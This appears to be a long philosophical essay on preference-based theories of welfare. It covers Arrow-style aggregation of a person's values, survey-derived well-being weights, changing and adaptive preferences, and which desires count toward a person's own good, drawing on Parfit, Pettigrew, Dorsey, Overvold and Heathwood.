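The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that Arrow's theorem does not apply to conflicts between moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of her argument is that a value can rank a given set of options in only one way. A voter who prefers A to B could have preferred B to A, or may do so later. But if the hours, pay and travel of two jobs are fixed, so is their ranking by what is good for Helen's children.

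This applies supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. Binder summarizes Hurley as claiming that Arrow's conditions are incompatible with this principle. The conflict comes from the requirement that the procedure work for every possible combination of rankings. If each of Helen's values can give only one ranking of these jobs, she doesn't need a procedure that would also work for other rankings of them.

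I think that would be a good answer if Helen's only aim were to choose a job, but it is less useful for building a welfare index.

 

That person wants one procedure for many people with different values, and has to choose it before learning what those values are. Binder defends the condition on roughly these grounds. The kind of standpoint also matters. "What is good for my children" may be a fixed standard, but "what I want as a parent" can change as the children grow up, or when Helen reads a book about child-rearing.

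Other versions of the theorem need only one set of rankings, so no value has to rank the same options differently. Robert Parks proved one in 1976, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently proved one the same year. These versions replace Arrow's fifth condition with neutrality. Suppose Helen favors one job over another as a parent and as a citizen but not as a scientist, and the same is true of a second pair of jobs. Neutrality requires her to settle both pairs the same way.

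It is hard to see why she should. In one pair, the scientific disadvantage might be an older microscope, and in the other it might be the end of her research. The pattern of rankings is the same, but she would be giving up far more in the second. Helen can take account of this difference, which a procedure that uses only rankings has to ignore.

### Weights and what they require

Arrow let his procedures use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Comparisons between people are hard, but the parent, the scientist and the citizen in this case are all Helen. She may well know how much each of these things matters to her. Suppose she scores the original three jobs from 0 to 10:

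| | As a parent | As a scientist | As a citizen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 9 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| University | 7 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Agency | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

The scores give the same three rankings as before, but adding them up produces no cycle. The university comes first because it is nearly as good for her children as the school and far better for her research. Adding up scores satisfies counterparts of all five conditions. In particular, the comparison between two jobs depends only on the scores of those two.

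But for the sum to mean anything, a point in one column has to be worth a known amount in the others. Let *a* be the number of scientific or civic points that one parental point is worth. The totals are then:

school = 9*a* + 7

university = 7*a* + 13

agency = 2*a* + 15

With *a* = 1 the university wins, as in the table. If *a* is above 3, the school wins. We cannot work out which value of *a* is right from cardinal information about each standpoint taken separately. If we know only that, for Helen as a parent, the step from the agency to the university is two and a half times the step from the university to the school, we could just as well multiply the whole parental column by 4. That would keep the ratio the same but change the winner. Amartya Sen proved the general result in 1970. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, cardinal utilities do not avoid the impossibility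 unless we can also compare them between people, or in Helen's case between standpoints.

She might not need numbers. Suppose she grades each job from each standpoint as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and compares the jobs by their middle grades. The school gets excellent, terrible and acceptable, so its middle grade is acceptable. The university gets good, excellent and poor, so its middle grade is good. The agency gets poor, acceptable and excellent, so its middle grade is acceptable, and the university wins again. With an odd number of standpoints, this method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. It still assumes that "good" for her children and "good" for her research are the same grade. If grading standards can vary freely between standpoints, a similar impossibility result applies.

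Some values may not be comparable even in this rough way. Binder mentions Joseph Raz's argument that for many people, ranking their children against sums of money is inconsistent with being a parent as they understand it. Such a person would reject the question of how much money would make up for losing a child. They do not have a very large *a* that a careful interviewer could discover.

But incomparability can be partial. Suppose Helen can say only that a parental point is worth between two and five of the others. Throughout that range, the school and the university both rank above the agency, so she can turn the agency down. Her preferences don't settle the choice between the school and the university, because their order reverses at *a* = 3. If there is nothing more to know about what she cares about, a preference-based theory has no basis for calling either of those two lives better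 for her, and giving each a precise number on an index would go beyond what her preferences support.

### Asking people for their weights

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, tried to measure such weights with a survey. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2014. Their starting point is that a person's utility depends on many aspects of life, such as health and freedom, written w₁, w₂ and so on. For small changes, the change in utility is approximately

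Δu ≈ m₁Δw₁ + m₂Δw₂ + …

where each m is a marginal utility, the amount by which utility rises when that aspect improves a little and the others stay the same. A government could ask people regularly how they are doing on each aspect and combine the answers, using the m's as weights. With consumer goods, economists can use market prices as weights, but nobody sells a sense of purpose by the pound, so the researchers had to ask people what they would trade for what.

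The researchers compiled a list of 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics, and from their own discussions. Of these, 113 concern the individual and 23 concern society, such as equality of opportunity in one's nation. Each question described two options that would differ over the next four years in two, three, four or six aspects and be about equal in everything else. For example, one option might rate somewhat higher on health and the other somewhat higher on financial security. Respondents said which option they preferred, and whether they preferred it slightly, somewhat or much. A computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each aspect affected people's choices.

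A commercial firm recruited the respondents online in December 2011. The main analysis covers 4,608 people in the United States and excludes anyone who finished in under eight minutes. The sample was varied, but it had a higher share of married, white and college-educated people than the population. Each respondent answered eleven questions framed as personal decisions and five that asked how they would vote on a national policy, along with some others that the researchers set aside.

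In the personal decisions, "the overall well-being of you and your family" had the largest weight, 0.46, meaning that the average answer shifted by 46 percent of the scale when this aspect went from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other. The happiness of one's family came second, health third, and being a good, moral person and living by one's own values fourth, at 0.40. Having a meaningful life was tenth and life satisfaction eleventh. Feelings ranked lower, with "how happy you feel" 39th and not feeling anxious 92nd, at 0.13.

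This is awkward for governments that track well-being with a few questions about happiness, satisfaction and anxiety. Three of the four researchers had argued in earlier work with Alex Rees-Jones that the usual questions may miss some of what people's preferences depend on. The new weights suggest that the questions could miss family, security and values, among other things.

### Problems with the units

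The survey has a problem similar to Helen's, who needed to know what a parental point was worth. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "much higher" meant for each aspect. If people imagine a cure for a serious illness when they read about much better health, but only a calmer week when they read about much less anxiety, health will get a larger weight even if they care equally about equal improvements. The researchers think people's judgments of what counts as "much" are arguably comparable across aspects, but they say an ideal survey would describe each change in that aspect's own units.

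People may also use the same words differently. One respondent's "somewhat prefer" could be as strong as another's "much prefer", just as two people with equally good lives might rate them 7 and 9 out of 10. The main estimates assume that everyone uses the scales in the same way and makes the same trade-offs. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that pooling answers is justified in theory only if both assumptions hold, and say that governments should avoid pooling. They had little choice, since one person's eleven questions, averaging just under four aspects each, would cover at most about 41 of the 113 personal aspects. Most of the main results held in the demographic and political groups they compared, which is reassuring about the averages. But if Helen's *a* were 1 and her neighbor's 5, an average of 3 would be wrong for both.

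Aspects can also overlap. Health is presumably part of the overall well-being of oneself and one's family, so an index that included both would count health twice. Leaving out some of the broad aspects made little difference to the estimated weights of the others, but someone building an index would still have to decide which ones to include.

The weights are also reliable only for small changes. Suppose someone's utility is health multiplied by income, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and both are now at 5. One more point of either would add the same amount of utility, so the two get equal weights and we can use their sum as the index. A move to health 2 and income 9 raises the index from 10 to 11 but lowers utility from 25 to 18. So a government that sees the index rise after a large change can't be sure that the person is better off. Someone choosing between careers has the same problem,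 because they need to evaluate large changes. A fall in the index does mean that the person is worse off, as long as their preferences are convex, which roughly means that they prefer a balance to extremes. In the example, if the sum drops below 10, the product must be below 25.

### What people say they want

Even with perfect units, it would be unclear what the answers express. Power over other people, social status, having a higher income than others, and fame after death were at the bottom of the list, with weights that were negative or close to zero. Yet much other research suggests that people care a good deal about status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that their respondents were reporting the preferences they would like to have, or a cleaned-up version of the ones they do have. They call the assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong", but they would still rather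 rely on what people say than on experts' opinions of what matters.

They also suggest that such answers might be better evidence of welfare than actual behavior, because people answering a survey can think calmly and avoid impulsive mistakes. This is plausible for someone who buys things when angry and regrets it, but less plausible on Heathwood's view that welfare depends on what genuinely attracts a person. If a man is delighted by every promotion but thinks it vulgar to care about status, his answers will leave out something good for him on that view.

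The respondents' answers also depended on whether they were choosing for themselves or voting. The table shows how some aspects ranked among the 108 that appeared in both kinds of question. In the policy questions, these aspects applied to everyone in the nation.

| Aspect | Rank in personal decisions | Rank in policy votes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 1 | 3 |
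| Health | 3 | 6 |
| Being moral and living by one's values | 4 | 2 |
| Financial security | 6 | 8 |
| Freedom of choice | 9 | 1 |

The two sets of weights were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.81, but freedom moved from ninth place to first. Helen might also give one set of weights as a parent and another as a citizen, and the survey provides no rule for combining them. The personal weights seem the natural choice for an index of her own welfare, because a vote for other people's freedom can express a view about justice, and it is disputed whether such preferences belong in her welfare at all.

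The personal weights have the same difficulty. The two largest are for aspects that explicitly include the person's family. A father who would accept worse health so that his daughter could be happy might give her happiness a very large weight, and the index would then count his sacrifice as an improvement in his own life. As with Ana's night at her father's bedside, we can't tell from his preference whether the choice is good for him.

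## The party and King Lear: preferences that change with the choice

The weights people gave in the survey, like Helen's scores for her three jobs, describe what they preferred when asked. But choosing a job, a spouse or even an evening's entertainment can change what a person prefers, and then it is unclear which preferences we should use to measure the result.

Parfit gives an example in which, if we judge two options by the preferences a person has after choosing, each would have been better than the other. He could go to a party, where he would eat, drink, dance and talk to his friends, or he could stay at home and read *King Lear*. Knowing what both would be like, he stays at home, and he never regrets it. But suppose he would never have regretted going to the party either. If his lack of regret shows that reading gave him the better evening, it would equally have shown that the party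 did.

Some invented ratings from 0 to 10 make the problem easier to see:

| | His rating of the party | His rating of *King Lear* |
|---|---|---|
| If he goes to the party | 6 | 5 |
| If he stays at home | 2 | 9 |

In Parfit's example, a man can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and he will prefer whichever he chooses. To decide which is better for him, Parfit compares the strength of the preferences he would have in each case. The man would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, so staying at home gives him the better evening. Parfit mentions theories on which neither option is better when a person's preferences would conflict like this, but he finds that implausible if one preference would be much stronger. Comparing strength also implies that someone can be glad all his life that he chose as he did, although another life would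 have been better for him.

### Lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream

We could measure how glad he would be by how much he prefers what he chose to the alternative, which is 1 point for the party and 7 for *King Lear*. Or we could use only his rating of what he gets, which is 6 for the party and 9 for *King Lear*. Both measures favor reading here, but they don't always agree.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a cafeteria that offers two menus, each a pill followed by a dessert. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and you then get the sorbet. The second makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, and you then get the ice cream. Suppose you would rate the sorbet 8 and the ice cream 9 after the first pill, and −9 and −8 after the second. You would wish you were eating the other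 dessert only if you chose the first menu, but that menu is obviously better because you get a dessert you love.

So the relevant comparison is between the sorbet as you would rate it after pill A and the ice cream as you would rate it after pill B. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, likewise concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. His main case is someone who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he doesn't. If he would rate his marriage 6 when married and his single life only 3 when single, he should marry, even though he will wish he hadn't.

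However, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that a preference theory risks incoherence if preferences determine what is *better* for us while desires determine what is *good* for us. The pills suggest how. Whichever pill you take, you prefer the ice cream, so by your preferences the ice cream is better. But you love the sorbet when you get it and hate the ice cream when you get it. A dessert that is bad for you would then be better than one that is good for you. To avoid this, it seems that the theory has to measure how much a person wants what he gets in each life, rather than which life he would rank higher while living one of them.

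That requires a common scale for both lives, just as Helen needed one for her standpoints. We can easily compare how much a man would enjoy two evenings, but a marriage might change his standards along with his tastes, so that a rating of 6 from the husband means something different from a 6 from the bachelor. Some philosophers doubt that we can compare strengths of preference even between a person's earlier and later selves.

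Nudges steer people toward one option by changing how a choice is presented. A common test for a nudge is whether people approve of it afterward, but this test has the same problem. Pettigrew takes up L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's 2019 objection that people may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values.

### A skydive for a fortieth birthday

Preferences also change on their own as people get older. The moral philosopher Richard Brandt considered this the fundamental difficulty for the theory. Someone may now want something he didn't want before and will later wish had not happened. Heathwood illustrates the objection with a man who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday. As the day approaches he loses interest, and when it comes he strongly wants not to go. Heathwood thinks it is plainly in the man's interest to stay on the ground,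 at least if he won't spend years regretting that he didn't jump.

People usually respect the wishes of the dead about their remains, which suggests they think past desires can matter. Suppose a woman wanted for decades to be buried in the churchyard of the village where she grew up, and still wanted this when she died. If her family buries her there for her sake, they seem to assume that satisfying a past desire can be good for her.

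Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, with different results:

| Rule | The skydive | The burial |
|---|---|---|
| Count desires from all times, and long-held ones for more | Jumping is better for him | Good for her |
| Count only desires about the present (Hare) | Staying on the ground is better | Makes no difference to her |
| Leave out past desires that were conditional on their own persistence (Parfit) | Staying on the ground is better, if his wish was conditional | Good for her |
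| Date the benefit to when the person had the desire (Dorsey) | Jumping benefits him in the years when he wanted to | Good for her while she was alive |

Counting desires from all times fits a natural idea of prudence. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which the person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires. But suppose the man wanted to jump at strength 6 for fifteen years, and his aversion on the day has strength 9. If each year counts separately, the past desire outweighs the present aversion by 90 to 9, and he should jump. If we ignore how long he had the desire, his aversion outweighs it by 9 to 6, but would not if he had once wanted to jump at strength 10. Heathwood suspects that the past desire is irrelevant, however long and strongly the man had it. Parfit concedes that giving extra weight to long-held desires may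 be a weakness in a theory.

The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare counted only what he called "now-for-now and then-for-then preferences", meaning preferences about what happens while one has them. This excludes the man's wish at twenty-five about his fortieth birthday and the woman's wish about her burial. Forrester's stricter version, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, also requires the person to be aware of having the desire and of getting its object.

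Hare's rule gives the right answer about the skydive, but it also excludes regret, because regret is a wish about the past. Suppose the man stays on the ground and strongly wishes for years afterward that he had jumped. Heathwood thinks it might then have been in his interest to force himself to jump, but Hare's rule doesn't count those later wishes.

### Wishes with an expiry date

Parfit's rule depends on what the person wanted. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the person wants the thing only if he still wants it when the time comes. Presumably the man at twenty-five didn't want to jump out of a plane in terror at forty, so his wish lapses. The woman's wish can't have been conditional in this way, since she knew she would be dead.

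Of the four rules, this one comes closest to common sense about both cases, but Parfit's own history is a problem for it. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire. If all unconditional past desires count, it seems that writing poems would still be good for him, even though he no longer wants to write them. That is hard to believe, although an unconditional desire might count for less once the person has abandoned it.

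It may also be unclear whether a desire was conditional. The man may never have considered that he might come to dread the jump. Or he may have expected to be frightened and wanted to go anyway, which makes it more plausible that jumping would be good for him.

In that case, though, the skydiver may not have changed his mind. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort, but who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people think he should not call one. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them, which would explain this reaction without giving weight to past values. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, also an atheist, who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a car accident on the way home, and calls for a priest as she is dying. We are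 much less inclined to object to her choice, because her values have changed. If the skydiver is more like Bill, jumping might satisfy what he wants now. An index would need to distinguish fear from a change of preference, even though either would lead him to cancel the booking.

### Benefits that arrive in the past

Dale Dorsey, in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013), starts instead from the question of when a satisfied desire benefits someone. He imagines wanting, in January 2010, to climb Mount Everest during 2012. In 2011 he loses the desire and becomes averse to the climb, but someone forces him to make it. Dorsey holds that an event can benefit a person at a given time only if the person wants it then. So if the climb benefits him at all, it benefits him in 2010.

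This sounds as if the climb changes the past. Bruckner's *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* defends the view against this charge, starting from the observation that many desires take time to satisfy. A defender can also point out that Dorsey's reaching the summit doesn't change anything that happened in 2010. The climb only settles whether a desire he had then was satisfied, much as an election settles whether a forecast was right.

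Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, doubts this, using the example of Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and joins a Japanese company in the hope that it will send him to Japan. By his late twenties he has lost all interest. When he is thirty, the company posts him there for two years, and he neither wants to go nor minds going. Choo finds it implausible that the posting benefits Gary at thirty, when he doesn't want it, or at twenty-one, when he doesn't yet have it.

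Choo holds that satisfying a desire about the future doesn't benefit someone who no longer has that desire, but that satisfying a present desire about the past can. A woman who sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang might take up singing seriously at fifty and want it to be true that she used to sing well. Choo thinks if she did sing well, this is good for her at fifty. Heathwood suggests a possible reason for this asymmetry. People can't experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future while they have the desire, but they are often aware that a desire about the present or the past is satisfied. This reason doesn't support Choo's claim about the singer, because she never finds out how well she sang.

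The asymmetry works well for the skydive, including the version with years of regret. It implies that the burial does the woman no good, but this may be less of a problem than it seems. Her family might follow her wishes out of respect or because they promised, and Heathwood is not sure that people follow such wishes to benefit the dead. Whether events after death can affect someone's welfare also depends on what the person's desire was about, which is a separate question.

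The dates Dorsey assigns to benefits make little difference to an index of a whole life. If the jump benefits the man's past more than it harms his present, it raises the total for his life, just as it would if we counted desires from all times. Dorsey considers the objection that it would be wild to play the organ today to make yesterday go better. Heathwood suggests that in a case like the skydive we may care only about present and future benefits, though we care about past benefits to the dead. If so, the man could reasonably refuse to jump even though jumping would make his life as a whole better for him. In *Prudence and past selves* (2018), Dorsey accepts that prudence requires equal concern for one's present and future, but argues that traditional accounts of prudence cannot easily accommodate the possibility of past benefits.

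### A person as a company

Pettigrew treats choices that may change our preferences as group decisions, much as we treated Helen's standpoints as voters. He compares a person to a company whose members are past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. He came to the problem after struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change how much he valued time with his friends.

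His proposal is to rate each outcome by a weighted average:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the utility that the person's earliest self gives to the outcome, U₂ is the utility that her next self gives it, and so on. The weights α add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person uses her present estimates of the probabilities. Pettigrew sees no need to average her beliefs too, because her present beliefs should already take account of what she learned in the past, whereas her present values need not take account of what she used to value.

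One of his characters, Aneri, has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. At the moment she values conformity slightly more than self-direction. She would find the police frustrating with her present values, but she expects to value conformity more if she joins. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose her present self rates the police career 3 and her future self as an officer would rate it 9, while both her present self and her future self as a conservation officer would rate conservation 8. If *w* is the weight of her present self, the totals are:

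police = 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

conservation = 8

Which career wins depends almost entirely on *w*, the weight we give her present self. The police career wins if *w* is less than 1/6. If *w* is 1/2, conservation wins by 8 to 6. But if her values change quickly, and we give equal weight to her present self and her self in each of the next thirty years, *w* is 1/31 and the police career wins by about 8.8 to 8.

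Pettigrew doesn't think rationality determines how much weight a person should give each of her selves. He offers considerations that she might find useful, most of which come from Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Aneri shares more memories, beliefs and values with her self next year than with her self at sixty, so she can reasonably give next year's self more weight. Pettigrew also thinks that if she had to weight all her selves equally, she would feel alienated from her own decisions, because they would depend so much on people she hardly recognizes as herself.

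Pettigrew also gives past selves some weight, particularly if they made sacrifices. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with school friends to practice and study. Two weeks ago she lost all interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. She has a university place partly because of her earlier work. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take this wish into account, and he thinks Blandine can do the same with the wishes of her past self.

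The comparison supports giving past selves a say in what Blandine does, but it is less useful for measuring her welfare. If Roshni goes to university for her grandmother's sake, this may be the right way to repay her even if it is no better for Roshni. To conclude that joining a band would make Blandine's life go better for her, we would also have to assume that what was good for the musician is part of Blandine's own good, as Dorsey's rule implies.

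Another drawback of measuring welfare with weights based on closeness is that the same career can get different scores at different ages. Suppose Aneri joins the police, and at every age gives 0.7 of the weight to the values she has then and 0.3 to her values at the other end of her career. At twenty-five she scores the police career at 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8, and at fifty-five she scores it at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2. Pettigrew accepts that weights like these can make a person's preferences shift over time, so that she might pay to swap one theater ticket for another in the morning and pay to swap back in the afternoon. He denies that this is irrational, since no alternative set of preferences would do better in every choice she might face. That may be a good defense of using such weights to make decisions, but a welfare index should measure how well Aneri's career went for her, and it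 is odd if the result depends on when she calculates it.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that closeness can also favor the wrong values. Pettigrew's Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although once he retires he will prefer to keep the money. His present self is closest to him, so closeness favors the commitment. Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but will later prefer to give it to charity. Closeness favors the portraits. Burri thinks it reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this. But it would be a mistake for a welfare index to weight her values this way, since giving to charity can be admirable without being better for Fernanda.

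### Preferences lowered to fit poor prospects

Equal weights keep the score steady, but they give Aneri a higher score for taking a job that makes her want less freedom. This may be harmless in her case, but it is more troubling when people with poor prospects learn to want only what they can get. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. As Heathwood puts the objection, a person who adapts successfully gets everything he wants, yet his situation seems unfortunate, and a desire theory may be unable to explain why.

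Jon Elster's essay *Sour Grapes* (1982) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if they have come to want only what is available. He distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want something else, which can be a sensible way of coping. Martha Nussbaum took up the problem in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for lower pay than the men and did not protest. Nussbaum concluded that we need a standard other than satisfied preferences, and proposed a list of things that every person should be able to do and be.

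H. E. Baber replied in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that women like Jayamma mostly don't prefer their conditions. They make the best of a bad set of options, and would take something better if they could get it. If so, a preference theory can easily explain why they are badly off, because they aren't getting what they would prefer. This seems right about many cases. Someone who doesn't complain about her wages may only think complaining is useless, and one could find out by asking whether she would like to earn as much as the men.

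But some people really do adapt, and Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adapted preferences are rational. He judges them by what the person thinks of them on reflection. A dancer who injures her knee, takes up teaching, and comes to prefer it need not be deceiving herself. If she is glad to have changed, it would be strange to insist that her life is going badly because she used to want something else. Elster would presumably reply that it matters how she came to change. She might approve on reflection of a preference that formed without her noticing, because the lack of options that produced it may also have shaped the standards she judges it by.

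Whether an index can record the loss depends partly on whether the person ever wanted more. The dancer spent years wanting a career on stage and never had one. If we count desires from all times, that frustration lowers her total. On Dorsey's rule, it made her life worse while she still had the ambition. Hare's rule excludes it. But a girl who grows up never imagining that she could go to school has no such desire, so none of these rules can count her lack of schooling as the frustration of something she once wanted.

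We could compare her life with the one she would have had with schooling, as Parfit did with the party and *King Lear*. Suppose that without schooling she wants three things, each at strength 8, and gets them all, for a Summative total of 24. With schooling she would have wanted ten things just as strongly and got six of them, for a total of (6 × 8) − (4 × 8) = 16. The comparison implies that she is better off without schooling. If she had got eight of the ten, her total with schooling would have been 48, and the comparison would favor schooling. So this kind of index counts her lack of schooling as a loss only if she would have satisfied enough of the new desires that schooling gave her.

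A Global theory would compare the two lives by which one she prefers. Without schooling she may be content with the life she knows, while with schooling she might be horrified at the thought of never having learned to read. Her horror seems to be good evidence of what she would miss without schooling. But it is a judgment about a life she isn't leading, and Bykvist and Pettigrew tell us to ignore such judgments in cases like the marriage and the two desserts.

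## The stranger who is cured: preferences about the wider world

The girl who never imagined going to school had too few desires for an index to reflect what she was missing. Desires can also be too broad, extending to things that seem to make no difference to how well a person's own life goes.

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that people believe is fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it.

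Parfit calls a theory unrestricted if it counts all of a person's desires, whatever they are about. On such a theory, the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, because he wanted it for its own sake and it happened. It doesn't matter that he never learns of it, and because his desire was strong, the benefit should be fairly large.

Parfit finds it implausible that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit himself better off, and most philosophers agree. The recovery is good for the stranger, but by then Parfit is no longer thinking about him, and it would be odd to congratulate Parfit. This is the best-known instance of the scope problem. Shelly Kagan gives a more unusual example, in which a fan of prime numbers hopes that the total number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, an unrestricted theory implies that the fan is better off.

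Rules about timing don't solve the problem. They would exclude Parfit's wish if he forgot it the next day, but not the prime-number fan's wish, because if that wish comes true, he still has it at the time. Heathwood's restriction to desires of genuine attraction doesn't help either, because the stranger's recovery does appeal to Parfit.

### Preferences about one's own life

Parfit's solution is the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about the person's own life. This excludes the wish about the stranger, but it still counts preferences about one's own life that are met or frustrated without one noticing. If Parfit strongly wants other people not to deceive him and they deceive him anyway, his life goes worse on this theory even if he never finds out.

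Parfit argues that a desire to live a life in which all of one's desires come true, whatever they are about, is not really about one's own life, so the restriction excludes it. It sounds as if it is about one's own life, and if it counted, the stranger's recovery would count too. Parfit compares the desire to what philosophers call a Cambridge change. If a man cuts his cheek while shaving, his face changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut one more cheek, but that is no real change in Confucius.

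Parfit then imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. He wants their lives to go well, and he might describe this as wanting to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. An avalanche kills one of the children, and he never learns of it. According to the Success Theory, this is not bad for him.

But suppose that before his exile he tried to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. One of them is now unemployable because of that education, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief, partly because of mistakes he made as their parent. He never learns this either, but Parfit thinks it is bad for him, because one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent and he has turned out not to be one.

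The verdict about the failed upbringing is plausible, but the comparison with Confucius doesn't explain it. Neither a breakdown in a distant country nor the avalanche changes the exile's body or mind. A better explanation seems to be that he tried to do something, and later events determined whether it worked.

The philosopher James Griffin suggests a boundary along these lines. He wants a stranger on a train to succeed and his own children to prosper, but only his children's prospering is one of the central ends on which the success of his life depends. Similarly, T. M. Scanlon thinks the chemical composition of a distant star would not normally affect the welfare of someone who has a wish about it, but it might if they were an astronomer who had devoted their life to a theory that the composition would confirm.

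Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, doubts that having something as an end makes this difference. He imagines that Parfit makes the stranger's cure one of his central ends and begins by offering some encouraging words. A few days later, while enrolling in medical school to do more, Parfit chokes to death on a chicken bone. Years afterward the stranger remembers the words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes his medicine and recovers. Lukas sees no more reason to think the recovery benefits Parfit here than in the original case.

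But Parfit's contribution in this story is small and depends on luck. If he had spent twenty years developing the medicine, it would be much more natural to regard the recovery as a success in his life. People who care intensely about something they do nothing to bring about are a clearer problem for Griffin's boundary.

### The fan whose team wins

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposes a more exact boundary, mainly to leave room for people to sacrifice their own interests. Apart from requirements that the person be informed and the desires rational, his test is logical. A person A's desire for an outcome *p* counts only if

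"*p* obtains at time *t*" entails "A exists at *t*".

The stranger can be healthy on a given day whether or not Parfit exists then, so Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery does not count. Parfit's desire to eat a good meal does count, because he can't eat one without existing. Overvold's reason for the test is that an outcome that could occur without the person existing appears logically irrelevant to that person's interests.

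Heathwood objects that Overvold's test excludes too much. A team can win a championship without any particular fan existing, so a fan's desire for the win fails the test. But some fans hope for a win as intently as they hope for anything about themselves, and it seems wrong to say that it does them no good merely because the desire wasn't about them.

Overvold anticipates this kind of objection. He allows that excluded outcomes can affect a person's welfare by causing other things she wants that do pass the test, such as being happy. A fan will presumably want to enjoy the victory, which she can't do without existing. But suppose she thinks it is bad luck to watch, so she goes for a walk during the final. She would gladly miss the match and every celebration if that helped the team. If her desire for the win has strength 9 and her desire to enjoy it has strength 2, Overvold's test counts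 only the weaker desire.

The test also includes too many desires. Parfit's wish to be living in a world where the stranger has recovered passes it, since he can't live in any world without existing. Overvold can't reply that this isn't really a wish about Parfit, because his test depends only on whether the desired outcome entails that the person exists. Barrett, citing David Velleman, gives the example of someone who most wants to do his duty. Nobody can do his duty without existing, so the test counts doing it as a benefit to him even when it ruins him.

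Hooker (1991), in *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy*, called the proposal appealing, but Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, found it counterintuitive. By then Brandt had rejected the desire theory altogether.

### An affair that the husband never discovers

The stranger's recovery may be irrelevant to Parfit's welfare because he doesn't know about it. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, suggests counting a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. On this view, the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, but the fan benefits as soon as she hears the result.

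It follows that the recovery would benefit Parfit if the stranger wrote to tell him about it. Heathwood thinks this is more plausible than the claim that Parfit benefits without ever hearing of the recovery. Barrett disagrees, and says that the recovery itself would not seem to make Parfit better off even if he had kept up the wish for years and then got the news. This disagreement may be hard to settle with examples, because the news would also give Parfit some pleasure that is difficult to set aside.

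Harms that people don't know about pose the greater difficulty. Suppose a man strongly wants his wife to be faithful, but she has an affair. He never finds out, and it affects nothing else he cares about. Many people think his life is worse for it. Lukas discusses a similar case from Thomas Nagel, in which a businessman's family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. Lukas argues that an awareness requirement can't explain what is wrong with this man's life, because he couldn't tell genuine love from pretense and so wouldn't be aware of being loved even if he were.

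Whether Lukas is right depends on what awareness means. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* distinguishes requirements that a person know, believe, or justifiably believe that a desire is satisfied. Suppose the husband's desire has strength 9. If his wife were faithful, he would ordinarily know it, and his welfare would be 9 higher. If she is having an affair, he can't know that she is faithful, because she isn't, so he gets 0. A knowledge requirement does imply that the affair makes him worse off, but only because he misses a benefit of 9, not because his frustrated desire counts as −9. If belief is enough, he gets 9 either way, since he believes she is faithful.

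In his paper, Heathwood defends the theory that welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants, even if the belief is false. He accepts that a thoroughly deceived person can have a high level of welfare, and suggests that we judge such a life unfavorably because it does badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. This may explain some of the pity we feel for the businessman. But a husband who discovers an affair is often upset about the years before he knew, and he would probably not agree that those years were as good for him as he had thought.

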